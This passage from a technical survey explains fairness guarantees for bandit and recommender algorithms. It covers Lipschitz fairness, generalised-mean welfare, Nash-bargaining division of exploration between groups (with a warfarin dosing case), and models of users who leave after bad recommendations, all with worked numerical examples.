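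In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) extend the rule to every type of user who might arrive, in every round. A platform that follows it can't rank one creator below another for speakers of a rare language until it has evidence about those speakers. The guarantee holds throughout $T$ rounds with probability at least $1 - 1/T$. When rewards are a weighted sum of the user's features, the guarantee raises the lowest achievable regret from the order of $\log T$ to $\log^2 T$. Over a million rounds, regret rises from about 14 to 191, ignoring constants.

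The extra factor comes from near-ties. After $t$ rounds, the algorithm can rank two options only if their rewards differ by more than about $\sqrt{\log T/t}$, and otherwise it has to choose between them at random. The model assumes that the share of users with such a near-tie is at most proportional to this margin. The reward lost on each such user is also at most about this margin, so the expected loss in round $t$ is around $\log T/t$. Summing over all rounds gives $\log^2 T$. An unconstrained algorithm can pick whichever option looks better, so its expected loss is closer to $1/t$ per round, which adds up to $\log T$.

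In a simulation with ten options and 5,000 rounds, the fair algorithm's regret was on the same scale as that of standard learning algorithms, and it made far fewer unfair choices. The theory for this case assumes that each option is clearly the best for some users, so it doesn't cover a catalogue with items that suit nobody.

Fairness between options clearly benefits a minority of users because the platform can't drop an item after five unlucky trials, which makes it much less likely to fall into the learning trap described earlier. But the guarantee requires many more trials. By a standard bound, the platform must show two items with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4 about 500 times each to tell them apart, if the chance of each estimate being too far off must be only 1 in 10,000. A platform that learns about each group separately would need 1,000 visits from each group.

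If the minority makes 1,000 visits in ten days, a guarantee designed to protect creators shows it the weaker item in half of them, compared with about 13% under an ordinary upper confidence bound rule. The guarantee could therefore drive away the users who have to try out the creators' work.

### Similar treatment of similar people

A user may also object that the platform treats someone almost identical very differently. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a rule against this for a platform with two options. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a user with features $x$ gets the first option. The rule, known as *Lipschitz fairness*, requires

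$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every possible pair of users. With $L = 2$, two users whose features are 0.1 apart can have probabilities that differ by at most 0.2. A smaller $L$ makes the rule stricter.

Without the rule, the best policy switches abruptly from one option to the other at the point where they are equally good. The rule forces a gradual change, so users near that point get a random choice. These users make up a share of order $1/L$, and each loses at most an amount of order $1/L$, so the average loss over all users is of order $1/L^2$. For example, suppose users are spread evenly over a feature $x$ that runs from 0 to 1, and the first option's advantage is $x - 1/2$. The average loss is then $1/(24L^2)$, or about 0.010 per user with $L = 2$ and 0.003 with $L = 4$.

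Both proposed algorithms start by giving every user a 50% chance of each option, so they satisfy the rule from the first round. But learning the best fair policy is slow when users have many features, because the platform has to work out how to randomise at every point along the boundary. With $d$ features, regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ for up to three features and $T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$ for more. Over a million rounds, regret is on the order of 1,000 with three features, 10,000 with four and 215,000 with ten. For one common way of measuring distance, Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

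The rule protects people near a cut-off from arbitrary differences, but it can hurt a group with different needs. In the first example, the majority preferred item A and the minority preferred item B. Suppose the groups are 0.1 apart on the operator's measure of similarity, and $L = 2$. The policy that gets the most clicks under the rule always shows item A to the majority, so it must show item A to the minority at least 80% of the time. Without the rule, minority users would always see item B.

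The operator could choose a measure that puts the groups further apart. But once they are far enough apart, the rule no longer limits how differently the platform treats them, and the platform could comply no matter how badly it served the minority.

### Protecting people who arrive early

Ordinary regret allows a platform to serve its first users very badly, as long as there are enough later users to make up for it. A stricter approach replaces the average reward with a *generalised mean*,

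$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $m_t$ is the expected reward of the person who arrives in round $t$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low rewards count for more. The limit at $p = 0$ is the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose the first 10 of 100 users have an expected reward of 0.1 and the other 90 have 0.6. The ordinary average is 0.55 and the geometric mean is 0.50. The $p$-mean is 0.40 for $p = -1$ and 0.28 for $p = -2$, and the minimum is 0.10.

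Moderate protection adds little to the loss in reward. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) proposes an algorithm that tries the options in random order until one has clearly performed well, then follows an ordinary upper confidence bound rule. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best option's reward is about $\sqrt{k/T}$ with $k$ options and $T$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better, even for the ordinary average. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends these measures to models in which a list of features describes each option.

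Strict protection requires many more users. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026) prove in *Price of Fairness in Bandits* that when $q = -p$ is above 1, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall much below $k^{q/2}/\sqrt{T}$. With ten options and $q = 3$, this bound is ten times the ordinary rate, so the platform needs 100 times as many users to reach the same shortfall.

The loss is so large because the first users choose without knowing which options are good. If only one of ten options is good, the first user has a one-in-ten chance of getting it, so their expected reward is a tenth of the best option's. With $q = 3$, that user counts as much in the sum as 1,000 users who get the best option.

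The 2026 paper also gives an algorithm that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, whereas the guarantee for the 2025 algorithm was worse by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The new algorithm puts the options in a random order and tries those near the top more often, until it finds one with a reliably positive reward. It then pairs each risky trial with that safe option. But no algorithm can make strict protection work quickly. With ten options and $q = 5$, the limit stays above 1 for the first 100,000 users, so it guarantees those users nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

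These measures would do little to keep most minorities on a platform, because the models assume that each option has the same value for every user. A platform that applied one to a mixed population could score well by settling on the majority's favourite, while the minority got the wrong item throughout. The guarantee would help a minority whose members mostly arrived early, or who would leave because of poor early trials. Even then, $m_t$ is an average over luck and the algorithm's random choices, so someone still gets the worst option. Taking the same means over groups instead of rounds would protect groups directly, which is the idea behind Nash bargaining between groups.

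### Matching the guarantee to the reason for leaving

| Why people leave | Guarantee that fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The service is inaccurate for their group | Equal loss, or the lowest possible loss for the worst-served group | Equal loss may only make service worse for others |
| One kind of mistake, such as wrongful rejection | An equal rate of that mistake | Other mistakes may increase |
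| The platform turns them down too often, whatever their qualifications | Statistical parity | More wrong decisions if the groups differ |
| Providers lose work to worse rivals | Fairness between options | Users sit through more trials, especially in small groups |
| Very similar people get different treatment | Lipschitz fairness | Limits how far the platform can adapt to a minority's needs |
| The first users get poor trials | A generalised mean over rounds | Ignores which group each user belongs to |
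| Nobody knows | None yet: test improvements on a random half of the group | Takes time and enough group members |

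## Dividing the cost of exploration between known groups

When groups share some of the same options, one group's trials can spare another group from making its own. A platform that knows which group each user belongs to can therefore decide who explores. Baek and Farias looked for a fair way to divide this exploration in a 2021 conference paper, which they expanded for *Management Science* in 2024. They took their answer from bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how to split the gains from cooperation.

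### What a group gains from shared data

In their model, the *grouped bandit*, each group can use only some of the options. For example, a video service may be licensed to show some films everywhere and others in only one country. The service knows which films each group can watch but has to learn how good the films are. In the basic version, a film has the same average reward for every group that can watch it.

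Each group's benchmark is the regret it would incur if the platform learned only from that group, using the best possible algorithm. Write $\tilde R_T^g$ for this benchmark and $R_T^g$ for the group's regret when the platform shares data between groups. The group's gain is

$$U_g = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\tilde R_T^g - R_T^g}{\log T}.$$

The formula divides by $\log T$, the natural logarithm, because the regret of the best algorithms grows in proportion to it.

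Sharing data can spare a group nearly all of its exploration. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) studied a "free rider" who watches someone else learn. If the two like the same things, the free rider's regret stays below a constant, while the regret of anyone learning alone grows with $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. If the other person follows an upper confidence bound rule, the free rider can achieve this by copying their most frequent choice, without knowing how much they enjoyed each option.

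Free riding is harder when tastes differ. Jung and colleagues prove that the free rider may then need to know both what other people like and what rewards they received. A good review of a noisy restaurant is little help to a diner who doesn't know whether the reviewer likes noise. Jung and colleagues' proof that free riding can work also requires the free rider's tastes to be a combination of other people's. A minority whose tastes mix those of different majority users could leave the exploring to them, but a minority with a need that nobody else has must explore for itself.

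### Why the lowest total regret is unfair

Suppose a platform has three items and two groups, A and B. Both groups can see the first item, which has a click rate of 0.3. Only group A can see the second, with a rate of 0.5, and only group B can see the third, with a rate of 0.7. The shared item is the worse choice for both groups, but the platform has to try it often enough to be sure of that.

By a classic result in bandit theory, any algorithm that does reasonably well whatever the true click rates are must show a worse item at least $\log T/\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ times. Here $p$ is the item's click rate, $q$ is the best item's rate, and

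$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart. If each group learned alone, the formula would give:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate of the best item | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Clicks lost per trial of the shared item | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| KL between the shared item and the best one | 0.082 | 0.339 |
| Trials needed, in units of $\log T$ | 12.15 | 2.95 |
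| Regret, in units of $\log T$ | 2.43 | 1.18 |

If the groups share data, 12.15 units of trials are enough for both. A trial adds half as much regret when a member of group A makes it, so total regret is lowest when group A makes them all. Group A's regret is then 2.43, the same as if it had explored alone, so it gains nothing from sharing and group B gains the full 1.18.

Baek and Farias prove that this happens whenever one group's best reward is lower than every other group's. The proof has three steps:

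1. Take an option that is worse than the best choice of every group that can use it. The platform has to try it often enough to satisfy the group that needs the most evidence. That is the group with the lowest best reward, because its best option is the hardest to tell apart from this one.
2. Each trial costs a group the difference between its best reward and the option's reward. This difference is smallest for the same group, so total regret can't be lower than if that group made every trial.
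3. KL-UCB, a refined upper confidence bound rule, reaches this minimum. Any other regret-optimal policy must therefore reach it too, which means that the other groups make a negligible number of the trials. The group with the lowest best reward makes as many as it would have made alone, so it gains nothing.

An ordinary upper confidence bound rule produces this outcome without using group labels to assign trials. The shared item's score rises slowly while nobody sees it. Once the score passes 0.5, the rule shows the item to group A, and the new data push the score back down. The score therefore almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which group B would see the item. In a simulation of a similar example, group B's regret barely grew after about the first 200 of 3,000 rounds.

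Baek and Farias call the group whose best option has the lowest reward the most "disadvantaged", but this group need not be the minority. If the majority's best option is worse than the minority's, the minority free-rides on the majority's exploration.

The conflict disappears if the shared item is the best one for some group. If its click rate were 0.6, it would be group A's best item. The platform would show it to group A anyway, and group B would learn about it without any extra exploration. Group A would still gain nothing, because group B can't try group A's other item.

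### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions, or axioms, for a fair agreement. Applied to groups on a platform, they are:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other division gives one group more without giving another less.
- *Symmetry*: if the groups are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Invariance to units*: measuring one group's gain on a different scale doesn't change the division.
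- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: ruling out divisions that the groups wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four is to maximise the product of the gains. The regret-optimal division leaves at least one group with no gain, which makes the product zero, so it is as unfair as possible by this measure.

In the three-item example, let $q$ be the share of trials that group B makes. Group A gains $2.43q$ and group B gains $1.18 - 4.86q$. The product of these gains is highest when group B makes about 12% of the trials ($q \approx 0.12$), which gives group A a gain of 0.30 and group B a gain of 0.59. The total gain is then 0.89, a quarter less than the 1.18 it would be if group B made no trials. Group B makes only half as many trials as it would have made alone.

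The Nash solution is also called *proportionally fair* because no other division gives some groups percentage increases in their gains that total more than the percentage reductions for the others. For example, switching to the regret-optimal division would double group B's gain, a 100% increase, but eliminate group A's, a 100% reduction.

The axiom about units is useful when groups differ in size. Dividing each group's gain by its number of members only changes the scale, so the operator gets the same split whether it measures gains per group or per person.

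Other definitions of fairness divide the same trials differently:

| Rule | Group B's share of trials | A's regret | B's regret | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 0% | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Nash solution | 12% | 2.14 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Equal gains | 16% | 2.04 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lowest regret for the worst-off group | 33% | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.81 | −0.44 |

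Baek and Farias chose Nash's axioms because these are the standard starting point, but also mention alternatives. One, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, replaces the last axiom and would give the same division as Nash's in this example, though not in general.

### The PF-UCB algorithm

A platform can't calculate the Nash solution in advance, because it doesn't know the click rates. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), estimates the solution as it learns. The platform chooses shares $q^g(a)$, the fraction of option $a$'s trials that group $g$ should make, to maximise

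$$\sum_g \log\left(\sum_a \Delta^g(a)\,\bigl[J^g(a) - q^g(a)\,J(a)\bigr]\right), \qquad \sum_g q^g(a) = 1.$$

Here $\Delta^g(a)$ is the reward that group $g$ loses on each trial, $J^g(a)$ is the number of trials it would need alone, and $J(a)$ is the number needed when groups share data, both in units of $\log T$. The inner sum is the group's gain, and maximising the sum of the logarithms of these gains also maximises their product. An option that is best for some group needs no deliberate trials, so its shares are zero.

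Each time a user arrives, the platform takes these steps:

1. It works out the shares from its current estimates of the rewards. If several solutions are equally good, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which keeps the shares from jumping around.
2. For each group, it finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, and it puts these options on a list.
3. It checks whether the list includes an option that the user can see and of which the user's group has made no more than its share of the trials. If so, it shows that option, choosing at random if there are several.
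4. Otherwise, it shows the user the option with the best average so far.

Suppose the platform has tried the shared item 1,000 times, 115 of them on group B, whose target share is 12.1%. If the item is on the list when a member of group B arrives, the platform shows it. If 130 of the trials had been on group B, the platform would have shown that user group B's best item instead.

The item is usually on the list because the platform needs more data about it for group A. The platform therefore sometimes shows members of group B an item it has already ruled out for them, purely to spare group A. This may be fair between the groups, but it would be hard to explain to the person who gets the bad recommendation.

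PF-UCB provably achieves the Nash solution in the long run for any set of rewards in the model. But groups in that model differ only in which options they can use, so it leaves out the many minorities that differ in what they like. Baek and Farias extend the method to contextual bandits, where the same option can suit some users better than others. They prove that the extended algorithm, PF-OAM, achieves the Nash solution if the corresponding optimisation problem has a single, finite solution that changes smoothly with the rewards. In their conference paper, they had described a version of this problem as having no unique solution, so it is unclear how many practical cases the proof covers.

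### The price of fairness

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the fraction of the total gain that the platform gives up:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{total gain at lowest regret} - \text{total gain under the Nash solution}}{\text{total gain at lowest regret}}.$$

The price differs from the increase in regret. In the three-item example, the price is 25%, while total regret rises by 12%, from 2.43 to 2.73.

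For two groups that share one bad item and each have a good one of their own, the price of fairness is $\tfrac12(1-\Delta_A/\Delta_B)$, where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the losses each group takes per trial and $\Delta_A$ is the smaller. The price is near zero when the two losses are nearly equal and approaches one half when group B's loss is much larger. Baek and Farias prove that it never exceeds one half when every item is available either to all groups or to only one.

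With $G$ groups and no such restriction, they prove that

$$\text{price} \le 1 - r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G}-1}{G}.$$

Each group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving any other group worse off than that group would be alone. The ratio $r$ is the smallest maximum gain divided by the largest. If $r = 1$, the limit is 18% for three groups, 47% for ten and 74% for fifty. In the three-item example, $r$ is 0.5 and the limit is 54%, more than twice the actual value.

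They also calculated the price for 500 random examples of each of several kinds:

| Number of groups | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random access, median price | 7.3% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Random access, 95th percentile | 28.9% | 17.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Skewed access, median price | 32.7% | 40.7% | 45.4% | 52.1% |
| Skewed access, 95th percentile | 63.2% | 76.4% | 84.5% | 92.4% |

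In the random examples, each group had a 50% chance of being able to use each of ten options. In the skewed ones, a privileged group could use every option, including the best one, which no other group could use. Each of the other groups had one good option and one bad one. Total regret is lowest when those groups test their own bad options and the privileged group learns from the results without adding to its own regret. Under the Nash solution, the privileged group takes over some of these trials, though each one adds more regret for it than for the other groups.

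Dividing exploration fairly reduces the total reward only slightly when the groups' options overlap in no particular pattern, but can reduce it greatly when one group has much better options than everyone else. An operator with rough estimates of the rewards can calculate the loss for its own platform before deciding.

These prices describe the long run. In the 3,000-round simulation, where the items had average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, the price was 6.5% and total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB. The corresponding long-run values from the formulas are 14% and 10%. The simulated groups diverged quickly enough for the theory to predict the direction of the effect, but the predicted values were more than twice the simulated ones.

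### The warfarin study

Baek and Farias applied the contextual version to warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause severe harm. They used a public dataset of about 5,700 patients from nine countries, which records the dose that doctors eventually settled on for each patient. The algorithm chooses a low, medium or high dose based on features such as age, weight and two genes.

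With patients grouped into three races, which the paper labels A, B and C, the results in units of $\log T$ were:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Regret at the lowest total | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Regret under the Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |
| Gain at the lowest total | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
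| Gain under the Nash solution | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

Sharing data in the way that minimizes total regret removes more than half of it, but group C bears 90% of what is left. The Nash solution more than triples group C's gain and raises total regret by only 1% above that minimum. Group C's regret falls by about a quarter from its level at the minimum, though it still bears 68% of the total. Group B's regret rises from 5.6 to 25.4, which is still about a third of what it would have been without shared data.

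Grouping by age made less difference. The gain for patients under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, the gain for older patients fell from 54.9 to 48.7, and the total gain fell by about 6%. Baek and Farias suggest that this is because age was one of the features and race wasn't. Patients of different races could have identical features, so a trial on one directly helped the others, whereas patients in different age groups never had identical features. (Their description of the data does list race as a feature, which would undermine this explanation.)

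Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the data, assumed it was correct, and calculated each group's long-run regret. They didn't run PF-OAM on a sequence of patients, so the table doesn't show how the first thousand patients would have fared. It does show that realistic data can produce a very uneven burden, and that in at least one such case evening it out barely increases total regret.

### Minimising the worst group's regret

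An operator may care more about how badly the worst-served group is treated than about what each group gains from cooperating. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) gives an algorithm, Col-UCB, that tries to minimize the highest regret of any group.

As in the basic grouped bandit, groups can use different options and share their data, but here every group makes a choice in every round. Col-UCB starts by trying each option a fixed number of times. It then keeps a list of options that could plausibly be the best one for some group whose best option hasn't been identified. In each round, it gives every group a probability of trying each of these options. It picks the probabilities to gather data on the least-tried options as fast as possible while keeping each group's expected loss in that round within a limit, which tightens as the estimates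 improve. A group that already has a much better option would lose a lot each time it tried one of these, so it tries them less often.

Unlike PF-UCB, Col-UCB has guarantees for a finite number of rounds. In the worst case, the highest regret of any group after $T$ rounds is within a factor of about $\log^2 T$ of the lowest that any algorithm could achieve. That factor is 191 for a million rounds, so the guarantee describes how regret grows rather than how large it is. With ten options, no more than ten groups and a million rounds, the published constants also require about 15,500 fixed trials of each option before the algorithm starts adapting. Blanchard and Goyal didn't try to make the constants small, and they report no experiments, so an operator would have to tune the method before using it.

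They also examine when cooperation reduces the worst group's regret. If all groups can use all options, the worst-case regret is divided by roughly the square root of the number of groups, so four groups about halve it. If no two groups share an option, sharing data does not help. Between these extremes, the benefit can be small unless very many groups share each option, on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ rounds, or 1,000 for a million rounds. This is because the groups that could help may have much better options of their own, so helping would add a lot to their regret. These are worst cases, and the algorithm does better when the options in contention are nearly as good as the helpers' own.

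Minimising the worst group's regret can leave a group worse off than if it had learned alone. In the last row of the table of rules above, group B's regret is 1.62, compared with 1.18 alone. The Nash solution never leaves a group worse off in the long run. But users don't know what would have happened if the platform had learned only from people like them. If they leave because of bad recommendations, the amount of regret matters more than the gain over learning alone, which favours Blanchard and Goyal's objective. If some groups visit more often than others, the operator would first have to divide each group's regret by its number of visits.

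### Users who belong to several groups

The methods so far put each user in one group, but people belong to several at once, such as an age group, a region and a language community. Eight overlapping groups can produce 256 combinations. A platform that learns about each combination separately may have very little data on most of them, even if all eight groups are large.

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, keep regret low for every overlapping group at once. Their method gives each group its own set of prediction rules, which "sleep" unless a member of that group arrives. A group with $T_g$ visits has regret of order $\sqrt{T_g \log N}$, where $N$ is the total number of rules. The operator can add a group partway through, for instance at the request of its members or an outside organisation, without weakening the guarantees for the others.

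The method's running time grows with the number of groups multiplied by the number of rules it compares. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by building on an ordinary learning algorithm instead of checking every rule. But this algorithm needs an outcome that shows how well each group's rule would have done, whereas a recommender records only how the user reacted to what it showed.

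Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, adapt the idea to recommenders. They first prove that a platform that uses no information about the current user loses a constant amount per visit forever if the best selection for the whole population isn't the best for some group. Such a platform can't use the user's own past clicks either, which weakens the result as an argument for group labels.

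Ling and Ziani then compare three ways of using the labels:

- *Intersection-fitting* runs a separate upper confidence bound rule for each combination of groups.
- *Inner-Outer UCB* learns about each group as a whole. When a user arrives, each of their groups proposes a set of items, and the platform shows the set with the highest average score.
- *Group-Item UCB* also learns about whole groups, but it scores each item by the highest score that any of the user's groups gives it, so one set can mix items from several groups.

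Only intersection-fitting has a guarantee, and it is weak for small combinations. With 15 items, one recommendation per visit and 200,000 visits, a combination that makes up 1% of users has 2,000 visits. The guarantee limits its loss to the equivalent of about 3,500 clicks, but it could lose at most 2,000. It would need roughly 6,250 visits before the guaranteed limit fell below the maximum possible loss.

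The other two methods can fail permanently. Their average for a group depends on which members happened to see an item, so it may be wrong for the others. Ling and Ziani construct a case in which these methods' regret grows in proportion to the number of visits.

In simulations, the best method depended on whether people's tastes could be predicted from their groups. One simulation used real patterns of membership in eight Goodreads book clubs and set each user's taste to the average of their clubs' tastes. When the platform recommended one item at a time, both methods that pool by group had lower regret than intersection-fitting for common and rare combinations. When it recommended five at a time, Group-Item UCB was still the best, but by the end Inner-Outer UCB had higher regret than intersection-fitting on common combinations.

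The other simulation used ratings from BoardGameGeek, a site for board-game fans, with nine game themes as the groups. Each combination's tastes came directly from the ratings, and intersection-fitting did better overall.

The Goodreads result follows largely from how Ling and Ziani constructed the tastes. The BoardGameGeek result is more realistic, but it may exaggerate how much combinations differ, because the simulation treats the noisy average of a few people's ratings as their true taste. Neither simulation used demographic groups. Ling and Ziani suggest, as future work, that an operator could start new combinations on pooled data and switch to separate estimates once they have enough visits.

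Small groups are at a disadvantage whatever the method. Ling and Ziani prove that in the worst case, any algorithm's regret for a group is at least of order $\sqrt{T_g}$, where $T_g$ is the group's number of visits. If one group makes a hundredth as many visits as another, its lower bound on regret per visit is therefore ten times higher.

### Fair division when people can leave

Dividing exploration fairly would keep people on a platform only if exploration were driving them away, and in the three-item example the division affects very few clicks. Over a million visits, $\log T$ is 13.8, so the platform tries the shared item about 168 times. The Nash solution moves about 20 of these trials from group A to group B, so group A loses about four fewer clicks and group B loses about eight more. By comparison, the bandit in the first section that ignored users' groups lost 30,000 clicks per million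 visits by showing the minority the wrong item. Using group information to choose the right item can matter far more than dividing the trials fairly.

The division matters more when there are many options to test or each mistake is serious, as with warfarin. With 1,000 shared items like the one in the example, it would save group A about 4,000 clicks.

A more serious problem for minorities is that the long-run guarantee doesn't account for group size. A group that makes up 1% of users has $\log(0.01\,T)$ in place of $\log T$, and the ratio between the two approaches one as $T$ grows, but on a real platform the difference is large. Suppose group A makes 10,000 of the million visits. An algorithm that counted only those visits would try the shared item on group A about 112 times. PF-UCB explores according to the platform's total traffic, so it would try the item on group A about 148 times,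 even with group B's help. By these formulas, which leave out luck and smaller terms, PF-UCB would leave group A worse off than learning alone until the platform had received about $3 \times 10^{16}$ visits. An operator might avoid this by basing the amount of exploration on each group's own visits, but Baek and Farias's proofs don't cover that version.

The guarantee also does not depend on who explores in the first weeks, for the same reason as in Baek and Farias's reply to Raghavan and colleagues. Baek and Farias list a finite-time version as future work, but point out that it is hard to define because nobody knows exactly how much regret a group would have incurred alone over a short period.

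All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. An operator that can't collect this data has to rely on methods such as distributionally robust optimisation, which protect groups without identifying them. *Ethical Bandits*, a marketing study of settings such as choosing which products to feature, warns that outright bans on using demographic data can lead bandit algorithms to systematically disadvantage minority customers.

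The methods also do not improve the options. Baek and Farias accept that unequal access to good options may be unfair, but they treat it as a separate problem because it would remain even if the platform knew every reward.

Every model in this section assumes that groups keep arriving at the same rate however the platform treats them. If members of group B leave because they are tired of testing items for group A, group A has to take over their trials. Unlike PF-UCB, policies that model departure can account for this.

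The possibility of leaving also changes which bargain is fair. In bargaining theory, the benchmark is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Baek and Farias assume that a group would then learn alone on the same platform, but no user can choose to do that. An unhappy user can go to a rival. If the rival already knows what group A likes, group A would have no regret there, and no division of the trials could make staying more attractive than leaving.

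An operator that fears losing a particular group could give that group's gain more weight in the product. This breaks the symmetry axiom, but it is easy to calculate. If group A's gain gets three times the weight of group B's, group B makes about 18% of the trials and the gains become 0.44 and 0.30. Group B is still better off than it would be alone, but it now has the stronger reason to complain.

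## Exploring when a bad experience can lose the user

Ordinary regret assumes that a user who gets a bad recommendation comes back for the next one. If the user may leave instead, the platform can also lose everything it would have gained from that user later.

Suppose users click on a platform's best item 80% of the time, and a user who doesn't click leaves for good with probability 0.25. If the platform always shows this item, the user leaves after each visit with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and so makes 20 visits and clicks 16 times on average. If the platform instead shows an item with a 40% click rate once, it loses 0.4 expected clicks on that visit. The chance that the user leaves also rises from 5% to 15%, which loses another 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 expected clicks. The total loss is 2 clicks, five times the ordinary regret, which includes only the loss on that visit.

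Write $p^*$ for the best item's click rate, $p$ for the other item's rate and $\lambda$ for the probability of leaving after a miss. The expected number of remaining clicks and the cost of one trial are

$$V^* = \frac{p^*}{\lambda(1-p^*)}, \qquad \text{cost} = (p^*-p)(1+\lambda V^*) = \frac{p^*-p}{1-p^*}.$$

The probability $\lambda$ cancels out of the expected loss from a trial. A patient user who leaves after only 5% of misses is less likely to leave because of the trial, but has 80 clicks left to lose instead of 16. Patience does reduce the expected loss if people also leave for unrelated reasons. If 5% of users leave after each visit regardless of what they see, the expected loss is about 1.2 clicks for the impatient user and 0.7 for the patient one.

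The possibility of losing users also makes finding a good item more valuable. An item with a click rate of 0.9 would bring 36 clicks per user instead of 16. A hundred trials of the bad item lose 200 clicks, and finding one item this good would make up that loss with 20 extra clicks from each of ten later users.

### When the platform doesn't know what the user likes

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform whose users belong to hidden types. Users arrive one at a time, and the platform recommends categories of content to each user until that user leaves. A user who clicks always stays for another recommendation, but one who doesn't may leave, with a probability that depends on the user's type and the category. The platform has to learn each type's tastes from many users while guessing the current user's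 type.

If there is only one type, the best policy always shows the same category. With two types, that can fail. In their example, every user leaves after the first miss:

| | Type x, 40% of users | Type y, 60% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Click rate, category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Always showing category 1 gives 0.633 clicks per user, and always showing category 2 gives 0.650. The best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 after six clicks. By then, the chance that the user is type x has risen from 40% to 44%, which makes category 1 the better choice. A platform that always shows one category loses a fixed amount on every user, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. In this example, always showing category 2 loses only about 17 clicks per million users.

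Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm compares whole policies instead of single items. It assigns each new user one policy for their entire stay, records their total clicks, and applies an upper confidence bound rule to those totals. The totals vary more than single clicks because a few users stay for a very long time, so the algorithm gives policies a larger uncertainty bonus at first. With two types and two categories, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. For a million users, that is about 1,000 clicks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

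However, low regret in this model doesn't protect a minority, because the benchmark is the policy that gets the most clicks from the average newcomer. Take the two items from the first section. The majority clicks on item A 60% of the time and item B 50% of the time, while the 10% minority clicks on A 30% of the time and B 60%. If everyone left after one miss, the best policy would be to show item A every time, so the platform could reach zero regret without ever showing item B. Anyone still present would have clicked every time, which makes them even more likely to be in the majority. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) has the same feature, since a session there ends at the first dislike.

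When some users stay after a miss, the platform can use their misses to infer which group they belong to. Suppose users have a one-in-four chance of leaving after each miss, and the platform switches a user to item B for good once it expects the switch to bring more clicks over the rest of their stay. It would then switch a newcomer who ignored item A three times in a row. About three-quarters of minority users would still leave before they ever saw item B, even though the platform knew both groups' tastes exactly.

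### Waiting for a safer moment

A platform can also choose when to explore. In *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, Yang, Liu and Ying (2022) let the chance of leaving depend on both the current item and the previous one. Their algorithm scores each item $a$ as

$$\bar\mu(a) \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log t + 4\log\log t}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\bar\mu(a)$ is the item's average so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the platform has shown it, and $t$ counts all recommendations. If the user liked the previous item, the algorithm adds the second term, which favours uncertain items. If the user disliked it, the algorithm subtracts the term, which favours items it already knows to be good.

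The timing of a trial can matter a great deal. Suppose users leave only after two misses in a row, and the two items again have click rates of 0.8 and 0.4. By Yang and colleagues' formulas, a trial loses 2 clicks just after a hit and 10 just after a miss. The researchers prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of visits if a mistake loses more clicks after a bad experience than after a good one. That condition can fail, for example, if a user who has had one miss will leave after the next item anyway, since a trial then loses only the immediate 0.4 clicks.

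In this model, "abandonment" means that a user ends a visit but comes back later, and the same item is best for every user. Besides the proofs, the evidence is from simulations, in which the algorithm had much lower regret than ordinary upper confidence bound rules.

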